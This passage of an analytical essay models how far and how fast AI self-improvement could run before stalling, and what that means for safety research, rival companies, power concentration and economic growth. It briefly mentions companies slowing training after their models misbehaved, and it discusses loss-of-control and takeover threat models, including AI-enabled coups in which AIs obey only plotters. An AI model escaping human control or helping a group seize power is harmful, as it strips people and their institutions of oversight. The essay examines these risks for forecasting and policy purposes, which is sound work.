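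Developers may also spend the time a stall gives them on something other than safety. Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". A company whose progress has stalled also has a commercial reason to use its AIs to restart it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes a dispute over how Anthropic has chosen between speed and safety so far. Nathan Calvin criticises its huge spending on compute and on speeding up AI research, and its decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that the spending is ordinary business and that the new policy gives the company necessary flexibility. He adds that Anthropic has made costly choices for safety, such as strict filters on biological information and the delayed release of Mythos. Cotra reports that both OpenAI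 and Anthropic slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety after their models misbehaved. Companies do sometimes give up speed for safety, but these slowdowns followed incidents that people had noticed.

Davidson and Houlden's growth model implies that a company could do much more safety research while slowing its software progress only modestly. The pace of progress depends on research labour raised to the power 0.3, so moving half of the AIs from capabilities to safety would slow it by only 19%. Moving nine-tenths would halve the pace, and the early loop would then stall after 10 doublings instead of 15. Safety experiments also need chips, and if the company moved half of its experimental compute as well as half of its AIs, progress would slow by 34%. If a shortage of experiments is the real constraint, capability researchers add less to progress than the model assumes, and moving them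 to safety would slow it less.

### Fifteen doublings in four months or eighteen

The number of doublings determines how capable AI becomes, but people's ability to respond also depends on how long the doublings take. The first 15 doublings take four months in the late loop and nearly 18 months in the early loop, though they produce equally capable AI.

| | 15 doublings in 4 months | 15 doublings in 18 months |
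|---|---|---|
| Work by 1,000 human reviewers | 330 person-years | 1,500 person-years |
| Outside assessments lasting eleven weeks | 1 | 7 |
| Length of the 15th doubling | 6 days | 11 weeks |
| Time for the next 15 doublings | 2 months | Almost 4 years or more |

METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. In that time, AI would go through five software doublings in the early loop, seven in the middle loop and eight in the late one. Eight doublings equal a year of AI progress at the recent rate, so the assessors would be describing systems that the company had long since replaced. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. By the fifth month of the late loop, AI would go through six doublings in a month.

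AI could help people assess its successors faster, which would partly make up for the lost time. But some of the work depends on people agreeing with one another, and committees, courts and governments will not match AI's 30-fold increase in thinking speed. Cotra argues that companies and outside scientists need to share detailed evidence about loss of control before they can write common safety standards. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and outsiders could judge whether the evaluators were any good.

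The early loop also gives people more time when they need it most. Its last four doublings take nearly nine of the 18 months, so people have months to study AI that is close to its final capability. In the late loop, doublings 12 to 15 take less than a month, and progress is still accelerating. Someone who knew only how capable the AI was could not tell these situations apart.

A company could slow a fast loop by pausing it. To spread the late loop's first 15 doublings over 18 months, it would have to pause for a total of 14 months. Even a few pauses of a month or two, for example after every five doublings, would let people test each large step before the next began.

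### Which planning error costs more

A planner who expects an early stall might prepare for a few hundred thousand AIs somewhat more capable than the best people, and expect people to have 18 months to get used to them. If the stall comes late, AI passes that level after four months and goes through 65 more doublings. People might then lose control permanently, and would be unable to learn from the mistake.

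A company that prepares for a late stall and gets an early one will have spent too much on safety and accepted too many delays. As a result, patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could have discovered, and officials might be less willing to believe the next warning. But the company can relax its precautions and keep most of the benefits.

The two planners would also have different amounts of time to correct their errors after discovering them. About two and a half months after full automation, the time software takes to double has risen from 11 days to 23 in the early loop, and the planner who prepared for a late stall can begin to relax. In the late loop, it has fallen to about seven days, and the planner who prepared for an early stall has only six weeks before AI becomes too capable for those preparations. To detect these changes, both planners would need better measurements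 than companies publish today.

A simple calculation shows how much worse the loss must be to justify preparing for a late stall. Let p be the chance of a late stall, e the chance that preparation would prevent the loss, L the size of the loss, and C the extra cost of preparing. The planner pays C wherever the stall comes, so preparing is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C

The closest published figure for p is Davidson and Houlden's 18% chance of ten years of AI progress within one year, or 12% after the adjustment for scarce experiments. If preparation has a one-in-four chance of working, L must be at least 22 times C at 18% and 33 times C at 12% to justify it. Permanent loss of control would be a large enough loss to justify most precautions a single company could take, even at 12%. It might not justify a long halt to all AI development, because the cost would be far larger and would include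 the risk that a less careful developer took the lead.

Planners can therefore prepare for more than one possible stall point. Before full automation, they can set up the measures that take a long time to arrange, including outside access to evidence, trained reviewers, and agreement on who can order a pause and on what grounds. They can postpone decisions that are easy to reverse, such as how many AIs to move to safety research, until they see whether each doubling is taking more or less time than the last.

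## What the stall point means for rivals and the balance of power

A company that pauses to test its AI gives its rivals time to catch up, so how long it can pause without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. During fast progress, a lead of a few months can become an enormous lead in capability, but most of that capability lead can disappear once progress slows.

### How a six-month lead grows and shrinks

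Suppose two companies have equal compute and follow the median path, which stalls after about 48 doublings, but one fully automates its research six months before the other. The gaps below come from running Davidson and Houlden's model once for each company, with the second run starting six months later, since the model does not include rivals.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Gap |
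|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 35.5 | 19.5 | 16 |
| 18 | 43 | 35.5 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The rival stays six months behind the leader throughout. Software doubles every three months before full automation, so the rival starts two doublings behind. Once the rival has automated its research, the gap equals the number of doublings the leader completed in the past six months. The gap peaks at about 20 doublings in month 8, then shrinks as the leader slows.

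At Greenblatt's rates, a gap of 19.5 doublings gives the leader about 16 times as many AIs as its rival, each thinking 1.8 times as fast and about three standard deviations more capable. By month 24, the leader has less than twice as many AIs, and each is only about half a standard deviation more capable. But by then the rival's AI is also far beyond what people can check, so a narrow gap doesn't make either company safe.

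The same calculation for all three loops shows how much the stall point matters.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Gap in early loop | Gap in middle loop | Gap in late loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 37.5 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The three cases look much alike after two years, but they differ before then. The late loop's gap reaches about 45 doublings in month 10, or more than five years of AI progress, while the early loop's never exceeds nine. The gap stays above ten doublings for about 13 months in the middle loop and 14 or 15 months in the late one. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would have roughly that long to do it.

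### Leaked methods and unequal compute

Leaks shorten a lead. If spies or departing staff gave the rival half of the methods it lacked in month 12, the gap would fall from 16 doublings to 8, and the rival would be three and a half months behind instead of six.

Differences in compute have a more lasting effect. A company with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and in the growth model, having twice as many of both speeds up progress by 52%. A rival with half the leader's compute therefore takes 52% longer to complete each doubling. The next table shows the gap for several rivals that all start six months late.

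| Rival | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 16 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Equal compute, and learns half the missing methods in month 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Twice the compute | 6 | 0 | Rival ahead by 1 |
| Half the compute | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| A seventh of the compute | 30 | 32 | 29 |

A rival with twice the leader's compute catches up in a year and a half. A rival with a seventh of the leader's compute barely closes the gap in the first two years, even though the leader has almost stalled. The usual expectation that leads shrink when progress slows therefore depends on the rivals having similar amounts of compute.

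China has roughly a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. But several companies share the American total, and a government could pool its country's chips in one project, so the gap between the two countries' leading developers could be much smaller.

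### How far apart developers are now

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a public measure of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

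The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for the balance of power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes that gap as narrower than the six to ten months the institute had measured for earlier models.

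These lags have not steadily shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Leads also grow as developers find new methods and shrink as others adopt them. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, *Are open models catching up*, open models were approaching GPT-4 when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o widened the gap, and DeepSeek V3 then nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024.

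The closest competition is between closed developers. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If one of these companies automated its research first, its nearest rival would probably be another American company with a similar amount of compute.

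Public scores can understate the real lead, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them and, as Raschka notes, may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader uses a model for three months before release, and a follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. The difference would matter more during fast progress, because a three-month lag equals one doubling at the old pace but would equal about ten doublings in the middle loop.

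### Training on a rival's outputs

Public lags may also be short because followers can learn from the leaders' released models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. It draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. An earlier Reuters investigation, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

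Distillation could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Reuters reports that its wider use could weaken US limits on selling advanced chips to China, because Chinese developers can draw on the capabilities of their American rivals. Distillation is a standard technique and isn't itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. It is less clear how much of the followers' progress depends on it.

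Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* supports the view that Chinese developers are capable in their own right. It attributes the success of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, to good work on known methods, including data, algorithms and training environments. It estimates that the gap, previously six to nine months, has shrunk to perhaps three to five.

If the leader stopped releasing models, followers that rely mainly on distillation would soon fall further behind, while those mostly doing their own research would be slowed much less. Distillation can narrow a lead, but it can't by itself put a follower ahead.

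### Turning a temporary lead into lasting power

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a large software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. The owner of the most chips and the best algorithms would improve its AI fastest, and could continue without supplies from anyone else.

The leader could use its AI to design weapons, break into rivals' computers, or make money faster than anyone else. Its advantage would fade as rivals caught up, unless it had gained something they could not later copy, such as control of the chip supply or of a government.

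Recent events in cybersecurity show that a lead can be valuable even if it is short. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities and much weaker safeguards. The researchers work with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's estimate of the lag is similar. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per version. The repairs defenders made during Anthropic's head start remain useful, even though others now have the capability.

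### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues warn that the people running the leading project might also use AI to stage a coup in their own country. Coup plotters normally need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can warn others or refuse to help. AIs that did these people's work and obeyed only the plotters would remove much of that protection.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the challenges of very rapid progress, calls this danger "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, and distinguishes it from an AI takeover. Solving alignment would not prevent a human takeover, because an AI that reliably follows its owner's instructions could help that owner seize power.

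The gap that matters for a coup is between the plotters and everyone who might stop them. If a company on the median path released nothing after full automation, it would be more than 35 doublings ahead of its own government after a year, however close its nearest competitor was. Even in the early loop, it would be nearly 13 doublings ahead. A stall would slow the growth of this gap, but the gap would remain unless the government and the public got access to comparable AI.

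*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties, and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Wider access also gives more people the means to attack computer systems or develop weapons. A government could reduce that risk by giving courts, legislators and independent auditors access without releasing the model to everyone.

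### The case that power depends on factories and deployment

Sceptics think a lead in software would bring much less power than this. Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would go far, argue that most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy. A company with brilliant AI researchers would still need factories to make drones, mines to supply them and customers to buy its products. Rivals with more industry might have more power even if their AI was less capable.

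The lead is short, which supports this objection. In the middle loop, the leader's gap stays above ten doublings for little more than a year, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Many weapons need physical tests, which more thinking can't fully replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

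But a leader doesn't have to build everything it uses. Hacking uses existing computers, and a coup transfers control of an existing army and economy. A company could hire manufacturers, or sell its AI to a government that already had weapons and factories. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a company starting from scratch could quickly outproduce or defeat a major country. It is weaker for cyberattacks and coups, and for a government that controlled the leading AI, because that government would already have much of the physical capital it needed.

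### Who gains when progress needs chips and factories

After a software stall, AI progress depends more on hardware. AI could help design better chips and eventually run the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues expect each additional feedback loop to spread power more widely.

| What AI improves | Who controls progress | Countries most involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
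| Software | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with influence from chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Owners of AI, chip suppliers and much of industry | United States and its allies, China, Gulf states and many others | Broadly distributed |

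If self-improvement stalls early, most later progress would depend on cooperation from companies and countries that the leader doesn't control. They could demand access to the leader's AI in return for chips, machinery or energy. If the stall comes late, the leader might have enough time and capability to secure those supplies before anyone else could bargain effectively.

In what Davidson and colleagues call the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude before slowing, and the hardware loops start later. At recent rates, that is about 24 software doublings, which falls between the early and middle stalls. Power would be concentrated at first and could then spread as hardware became more important. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude and shortens the delays in making hardware, so the hardware loops start before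 progress visibly slows. The original leader would then have a much better chance of staying in control than in the bumpy scenario.

A wider distribution of power would not necessarily favour democracies. Davidson and colleagues think countries that are willing and able to expand industry quickly would benefit, and that authoritarian governments might generally find this easier. An early stall would reduce the risk that one American company dominates, but it could also strengthen China or the Gulf states relative to the United States.

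### Spending a lead on safety

A leader six months ahead of an equal rival can pause whenever it likes, for up to six months in total, before the rival catches up. If it pauses after 19.5 doublings, it gets six months to study AI of that capability while the rival goes through the same 19.5 doublings.

Six months is useful but may not be enough. Spreading the late loop's first 15 doublings over 18 months would take 14 months of pauses. A leader with twice the rival's compute would have about eight months available for pauses by that point, because the rival would also progress more slowly. To pause longer, the leader would have to accept losing its lead or persuade the rival to pause too.

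The leader could instead keep improving its AI and sell access to older versions. If it sold its month 9 model in month 12 of the middle loop, a rival that copied the model perfectly would still be about seven doublings behind. Selling the newest model could close the gap entirely. By month 24, a three-month delay would keep the rival fewer than two doublings behind, so a leader near a stall gives up less by selling its best AI.

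Sales would pay for more chips and give more people a stake in the leader's success. They would also spread dangerous capabilities, so the leader's commercial interests could conflict with its reasons for pausing.

### Racing, pausing and making agreements

The expected stall point changes how much a company fears falling behind. In the early loop, a company six months behind is never more than nine doublings short, and the gap falls to four within another six months, so the company can accept a competitor going first. In the late loop, the gap could reach 45 doublings, and the company may doubt that the leader will let it catch up.

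That fear could also make conflict more likely. A government that expected a rival to become unbeatable within ten months would have a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres or steal its models before then. If it expected an early stall, it could wait and catch up without risking conflict.

Leaders might make poor decisions under such pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the past century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. In the late loop, more than eight years of AI progress happen in the first year. Politics needn't speed up as much, but leaders would have to respond to new capabilities before they understood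 the previous ones.

A late stall makes an agreement to pause both more valuable and harder to keep. Both sides could lose control of their AI if they raced, so each would benefit from a joint pause. But suppose both agree to stop after 15 doublings and one secretly resumes. In a month, it would gain about six more doublings in the late loop, compared with a third of a doubling in the early loop, which has stalled by then.

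Inspectors would have to detect cheating within about ten days in the late loop to keep the gain below two doublings, but could take six months in the early one. Ten days is very little time to find secret research on chips a company already owns. Negotiators might do better to limit how many chips can run AI research during a pause, since a cheater with fewer chips would progress more slowly.

| | Early stall | Late stall |
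|---|---|---|
| Reward for being six months ahead | Modest and brief | Very large for about a year |
| Cost of pausing alone | A few doublings, mostly recoverable | Possible permanent loss of position |
| Value of a joint pause | Time to fix problems | Possibly the only way to keep control |
| Ease of keeping an agreement | Cheating brings little | Cheating pays within days |

Neither side will know in advance which column applies. Both therefore have a reason to negotiate before full automation, while either could still end up behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. A side that is already 20 doublings ahead has much less reason to offer terms, and its rival has much less to trade.

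## What the stall point means for deployment and economic growth

AI can still change the economy after its software self-improvement stalls. Companies keep buying chips to run more copies of the AI they already have, and the chips keep getting better. Businesses also keep finding uses for AI, often years after it became able to do the work. How much this adds to the economy depends on how quickly the supply of compute can grow and on whether the abilities AI gained during self-improvement are useful outside AI research.

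### How quickly compute is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The agent figure also accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data. If the chips of Davidson and Houlden's example company improved at the agent rate, its 240,000 AIs at an early stall would become 1.1 million a year later, with no improvement in software.

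The leading AI companies have grown faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had room to grow this fast because together they used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At those growth rates, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that, the two companies could grow little faster than the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, nearly 1% of the world economy.

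Several shortages could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI found that shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, limited AI chip production in 2025. AI already draws tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a finished data centre cannot run until it is connected to the grid. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money may also run short. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

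### One more year of AI progress from chips alone

One year of AI progress at recent rates equals roughly a tenfold gain in effective compute. If software stopped improving altogether, training compute would have to grow roughly tenfold to deliver that gain. The table is based on the assumptions that training keeps a constant share of all compute and that extra compute stays as useful as it has been.

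| Growth in compute | Basis | Time to deliver one year of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Largest training runs since 2020 | 17 months |
| 4× a year | OpenAI's total compute, 2024–2025 | 20 months |
| 2.5× a year | AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 | 30 months |
| Slowing | Flat spending, with chips 30% better value each year | 57 months |

A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 30 months at the nine-month doubling time. Davidson and Houlden sometimes count a year of progress as four doublings, which would take 36 months.

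The last row shows a stock of chips that grew 2.6-fold a year until annual spending became constant, assuming no chips wear out. Total compute still grows tenfold in under five years, but the next tenfold increase takes eight more years. A halt in spending growth would therefore slow AI progress severely but not stop it.

There is also a more distant limit on the size of training runs. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the largest runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before running into limits on power and other inputs. That growth would be worth four years of AI progress and would take ten years at 2.5-fold a year.

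Software would keep improving after the stall, helped by new chips. In the early loop, each software doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but doubling a company's compute speeds up software research by 52%, enough to offset three of those increases. If compute doubles every nine months, software can therefore keep doubling four times a year, the same pace as before full automation. With fixed compute, software progress would continue to slow after the stall.

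At that pace, software adds half a year of AI progress per calendar year and new chips add another 0.4 years, so one further year of progress takes about 13 months. In the middle loop, returns have fallen further by the time of the stall, so the same growth in compute supports only about 3.3 software doublings a year, and fewer later on.

An early stall would end only if compute doubled faster than every nine months. If compute doubled every six months, software would eventually double six times a year, 50% faster than its old pace.

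### How AI could speed up the supply of chips

AI could make compute grow faster by improving chips or by making more of them. Davidson and colleagues analyse these as separate feedback loops. The chip technology loop covers research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds TSMC's machines). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

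| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Main delay | Many months to make enough of the new chips | Years to build factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | About 65% | About 80% |
| Possible growth in compute | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Both loops are slower than the software loop, which can spread an improvement to every chip a company owns within days. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but the industry needs about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If a new design doubled performance, a year's production would triple total compute instead of doubling it. Larger changes to the manufacturing process take longer still, because engineers must first install new machines.

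AI will probably also take longer to automate chip research and production. Much of the research knowledge passes from one specialist to another and is not available as training data, and experiments have to take place in the physical world. Automating production also requires capable robots.

Once automated, however, the hardware loops may be stronger than the software loop, which Davidson and colleagues give only about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself. Historically, each doubling of research inputs has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower if thinking increased without more laboratories and equipment, but it could fall a long way and still exceed 1, the threshold for acceleration. If robots can build more robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. These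 odds are rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

If each tenfold gain in compute counts as a year of AI progress, the limits in the table allow for about 11 years' worth of progress from hardware. Added to the two years' worth from an early stall, this would take AI further than a late stall does by itself. But it might take decades, because 11 tenfold increases in compute would take more than 27 years at today's growth rate. In what Davidson and colleagues call the "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology are not enough to make progress accelerate. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only after AI can also expand chip production. A planner who sees software stall early should therefore watch for automation in chip companies and factories, where a second period of rapid progress could begin.

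The slower loop through money, in which AI's revenue and the investment it attracts pay for more compute, is already running. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors still supply much of the money AI companies spend, so this loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as what it earns now. Anything that delays the use of AI, such as regulation or cautious customers, could therefore slow the growth of compute too.

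### Abilities that help AI research and abilities that help everyone else

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI's own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could get much better at speeding up training code while barely improving at running a hospital ward.

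Whether broad capabilities accelerate along with software depends on how strongly better software improves them and whether that effect weakens over time. Suppose the loop's total elasticity is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so software accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% improvement in software weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.2%. The combined figure is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows even while software speeds up.

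The effect might weaken because AI lacks training data for work outside computing. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term, mainly in software, games, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answer. Adoption has been uneven in the same way. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. But when economists surveyed more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

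Self-improvement could therefore continue through many doublings without changing the economy much. A software doubling is defined by its usefulness to AI research, so even 80 doublings would not guarantee that AI gets better at nursing, construction or sales. AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and design new materials on a computer while most people's jobs stayed much the same.

The later the stall comes, the harder it is to believe that progress would stay narrow. Full automation of AI research already requires AI to plan long projects and judge which results matter, and both skills are useful in many other jobs. AI researchers could also work on the weaknesses that keep AI out of those jobs. Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that poor learning ability limits how productive today's models can be. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still rejects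 the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, although Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. If AI researchers found an algorithm that let models learn a new job from a few examples, narrow progress could quickly become broad.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview that people could have very little chance of competing even with an AI trained entirely inside a data centre (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

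Conversely, AI could have a large effect on the economy despite an early stall. AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company can probably do a great deal of other work on computers, even if its software hardly improves again. Companies would still need to connect it to their records, redesign jobs around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. This work could continue for years after the stall, while the supply of chips to run the AI kept growing.

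### Broad automation or automated research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the wide use of AI will matter most, regardless of where self-improvement stalls. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, to public and private research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

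They then compare AI that adds to labour throughout the economy with AI that adds to research. A 10% increase in labour raises output by about 6%, while they estimate that a 10% increase in research raises it by only about a fifth as much. The country also spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour. Companies have another reason to sell AI for ordinary work, because much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it.

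Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other jobs. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six. The rest require laboratory skills, coordination with other people or work on long projects. By the time AI can do all of these, they argue, it will already have automated many routine jobs.

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, made a similar point on Patel's podcast. He compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Mechanize's founders have a commercial interest in broad automation, but the comparison usefully illustrates that a single abundant input rarely transforms an economy without other changes.

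People who expect research to matter more can reply that its past contribution was small because the supply of researchers grew slowly, by about 4% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a conservative scenario with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs. In that scenario, total research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, because algorithms keep improving and companies run more copies. That produces more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade in the paper's growth model. The calculation treats thinking as the only input to research, so it overstates progress in fields that need slow experiments. But even a much smaller gain would make the historical one-fifth a poor guide to research's future contribution.

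The example of medical scientists is also a weak guide to AI research, which doesn't require laboratory work. AI companies control their own workflows and can produce the data needed to automate them. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that they will concentrate on improving their models' AI research abilities, because those gains compound. For a year or two, public models might then be much worse at unrelated work than they could be. AI would change the work of teachers and novelists later than that of AI researchers, but more abruptly.

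Recent evidence favours this order. According to Epoch AI, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has been doubling roughly every month. Most executives in the survey, by contrast, had seen no effect. But heavy use falls short of full automation, and Erdil and Barnett could still be right that the last parts of research will be as hard to automate as most other jobs.

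AI could automate its own research before anything else and still create most of its value later, in ordinary work, so the disagreement about value is easier to resolve than it looks. Forecasting the stall requires knowing whether AI will automate its own research before other work, while forecasting economic growth requires knowing how widely AI will spread.

The two camps have also moved closer together. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November podcast debate in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both thought even Erdil's probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

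### Selling AI or keeping it for research

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between customers and its own research. How much progress it loses by selling compute depends on how fast its research is going. In the growth model, giving half of research compute to customers slows software progress by 34%. The table shows how much AI progress a company would lose by doing this for one month, and how outdated an AI system would be if a customer took six months to install it.

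| | Early loop | Middle loop | Late loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress lost in a month, at the loop's fastest pace | 1.4 months | 1.8 months | 4.8 months |
| AI progress lost in a month, at the stall | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Software doublings during a six-month installation that starts at full automation | 9 | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| Software doublings during a six-month installation that starts at the stall | 2 | 2 | 2 |

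The economy might change least while AI is improving fastest. A company late in the self-improvement loop would have a strong reason to keep its chips for research, especially if it feared falling behind a rival. Customers would also have less reason to buy, since a business that redesigned its work around one model would soon have to do it again.

After a stall, a company can sell more compute with little loss to its research, and the revenue pays for the new chips that further progress now depends on. The company would also have less reason to hold back a finished model for commercial advantage, though it might still do so if the model was dangerous. Customers could expect a system to stay up to date long enough to repay the cost of installing it.

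Scarce compute would still limit who could use the best AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that if demand for agents outgrows the supply of chips, the price of the most capable models will rise and everyday users will move to smaller ones. Those users might not end up with worse AI than before, because small models are improving quickly. But businesses that could afford the best models might pull ahead of those that could not.

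The size of the change that follows depends on where software progress stalled. Businesses would have about two years' worth of AI progress to absorb after an early stall and about ten after a late one, on top of what AI could already do at full automation. After a late stall, companies that had reserved their chips for research could also suddenly offer all of that progress for sale. The most disruptive period for workers could therefore begin with a late stall, even though AI would be improving more slowly by then.

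### How fast institutions would have to adapt

Sudden change usually harms workers more than gradual change. Cunningham and colleagues cite the "China shock", in which rapid growth in Chinese imports displaced many American manufacturing workers. Some economists attribute the harm partly to the speed of that growth. A government that expects an early stall can plan for AI to spread over several years, and can adjust retraining, taxes and unemployment benefits as it learns which jobs are changing. If it expects a late stall, it may not have time to pass new laws, so it needs rules that take effect automatically, such as benefits that rise with unemployment.

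The law requires some delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting. At the late loop's fastest pace, AI would make about seven months' worth of progress during the notice period. After a stall, it would make about a week's worth from software. Regulators could shorten such delays in advance for decisions about AI, but this would reduce the public scrutiny that the delays allow.

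Governments also need political support to act. Epoch AI expects waves of automation to change public opinion well before AI has its largest effects, which would give voters and officials years of experience with automation. This early shift in opinion is much less likely if companies automate their own research first and use most of their chips for that research. Governments might then have to decide how to control AI far more capable than any person while most voters have seen little change in their own work.
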